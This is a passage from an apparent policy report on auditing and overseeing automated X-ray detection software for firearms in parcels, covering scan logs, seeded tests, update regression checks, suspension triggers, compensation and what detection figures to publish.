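Every scan should be traceable to the scanner, the software version and the threshold used for each type of item, and to the official who approved them. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a missed gun months later cannot tell whether today's software would have caught it.

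The log should include every alarm, the reviewer's decision and reason, the time spent on the image, any override or cancellation, and what officers found in the parcel. For parcels without an alarm, it should keep the highest score the software gave, which can show whether a lower threshold would have flagged a missed gun.

A large agency could easily store six months of scans. A scan of 1,200 by 900 pixels, with two energy readings of two bytes each per pixel, takes up 4.3 megabytes. With two views per parcel, a million parcels need about 8.6 terabytes, so a site that handles 55 million parcels a year would need roughly 240 terabytes for six months of scans.

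Privacy is a better reason to limit retention, since the scans show what people buy and send. A service could delete unflagged images after six months and keep the rest of the log for several years, with names and addresses removed.

An outside body should run seeded tests at least once a year and check in the log that the threshold during the test was the one used on ordinary days. Otherwise, a service could lower its threshold for the test to get a better detection rate, then raise the threshold afterwards.

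Any software update or change of threshold requires a new test. The quickest way is to run the old and new versions on the same stored scans that the supplier has never seen, and list the items on which they differ. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 targets and the new one finds 960. The new version may find 30 complete pistols that the old one missed, but miss 20 conversion devices that the old one found, and that loss would outweigh the gain. The tester should replace some of the scans each time, so that suppliers cannot gradually tune their software to them.

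The service should also agree in advance on limits that trigger suspension. These are illustrations:

| Trigger | Immediate step |
|---|---|
| Detection of any type of component falls below the agreed minimum in a seeded test | Return to the previous version, or have reviewers view every image |
| Alarms exceed what reviewers can handle for two days | Add staff or scan fewer parcels, but leave the threshold alone until an official approves a change |
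| Reviewers dismiss more than a set share of correct alarms on seeded parcels | Reduce the workload and require a second review |
| A cancellation fails to reach someone who then acts on the alarm | Stop sending alarms outside the site until staff have fixed the cause |

China Customs already withdraws algorithms that raise too many false alarms. A limit on misses is at least as important, because false alarms annoy staff every day while misses go unnoticed.

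A service can realistically suspend the software only if it has a fallback. In the running example, viewing every image takes about 50 times as long as viewing only the flagged ones, so a service that has cut staff because of the software cannot quickly return to viewing every image. It needs an earlier version of the software that still works, reviewers it can borrow, or a plan to X-ray only the highest-risk parcels.

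Redress should not depend on working out who was at fault. Addressees should be able to appeal the seizure of a parcel and should be paid promptly for goods that officers damage in a needless search. The operator could pay first and recover the money from the supplier if the contract allows it. If officers opened all 19,800 falsely flagged parcels in the running example and damaged 1% of them, at €30 each, compensation would come to about €6,000 per million parcels, or less than one cent per parcel.

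### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Agencies have a strong argument for keeping detection limits secret. Traffickers could use a table of detection rates by component to see which parts are most likely to get through, and results by site to see where to send them. Publishing a weakness could also do harm if the supplier needs months to correct it.

Secrecy also protects poor software and poor management. Outsiders could not check Evolv's claims from its advertising, and buyers of parcel detectors have much the same problem today. If one customs service discovers that a product misses a certain part and tells nobody, others may buy the same product. The public cannot judge whether searching millions of private parcels is worthwhile without knowing how many guns the searches find or how many harmless parcels officers open. Secrecy may also protect less than agencies hope, because traffickers can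 learn something from seeing which of their parcels arrive.

The two arguments apply to different figures, so an agency can publish some and restrict others. Counts of parcels scanned, alarms, parcels opened, guns found, suspensions and upheld complaints would help a trafficker very little if the agency combined the figures from all its sites and published them a year later. Thresholds, test items and detection rates for individual components should go only to auditors, a parliamentary committee and, where a case requires it, a judge. CASRA already does something similar, producing a public report and a restricted one for regulators.

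The hardest decision is whether to publish the overall detection rate. Because a high rate may deter traffickers and a low one may encourage them, agencies will be tempted to publish only good results. Readers would then learn to assume that an unpublished rate is low. An agency could instead commit to publishing the rate every year as a broad range, such as "80% to 90%", along with whether its software met the minimum and how many different weapons the outside tester used.
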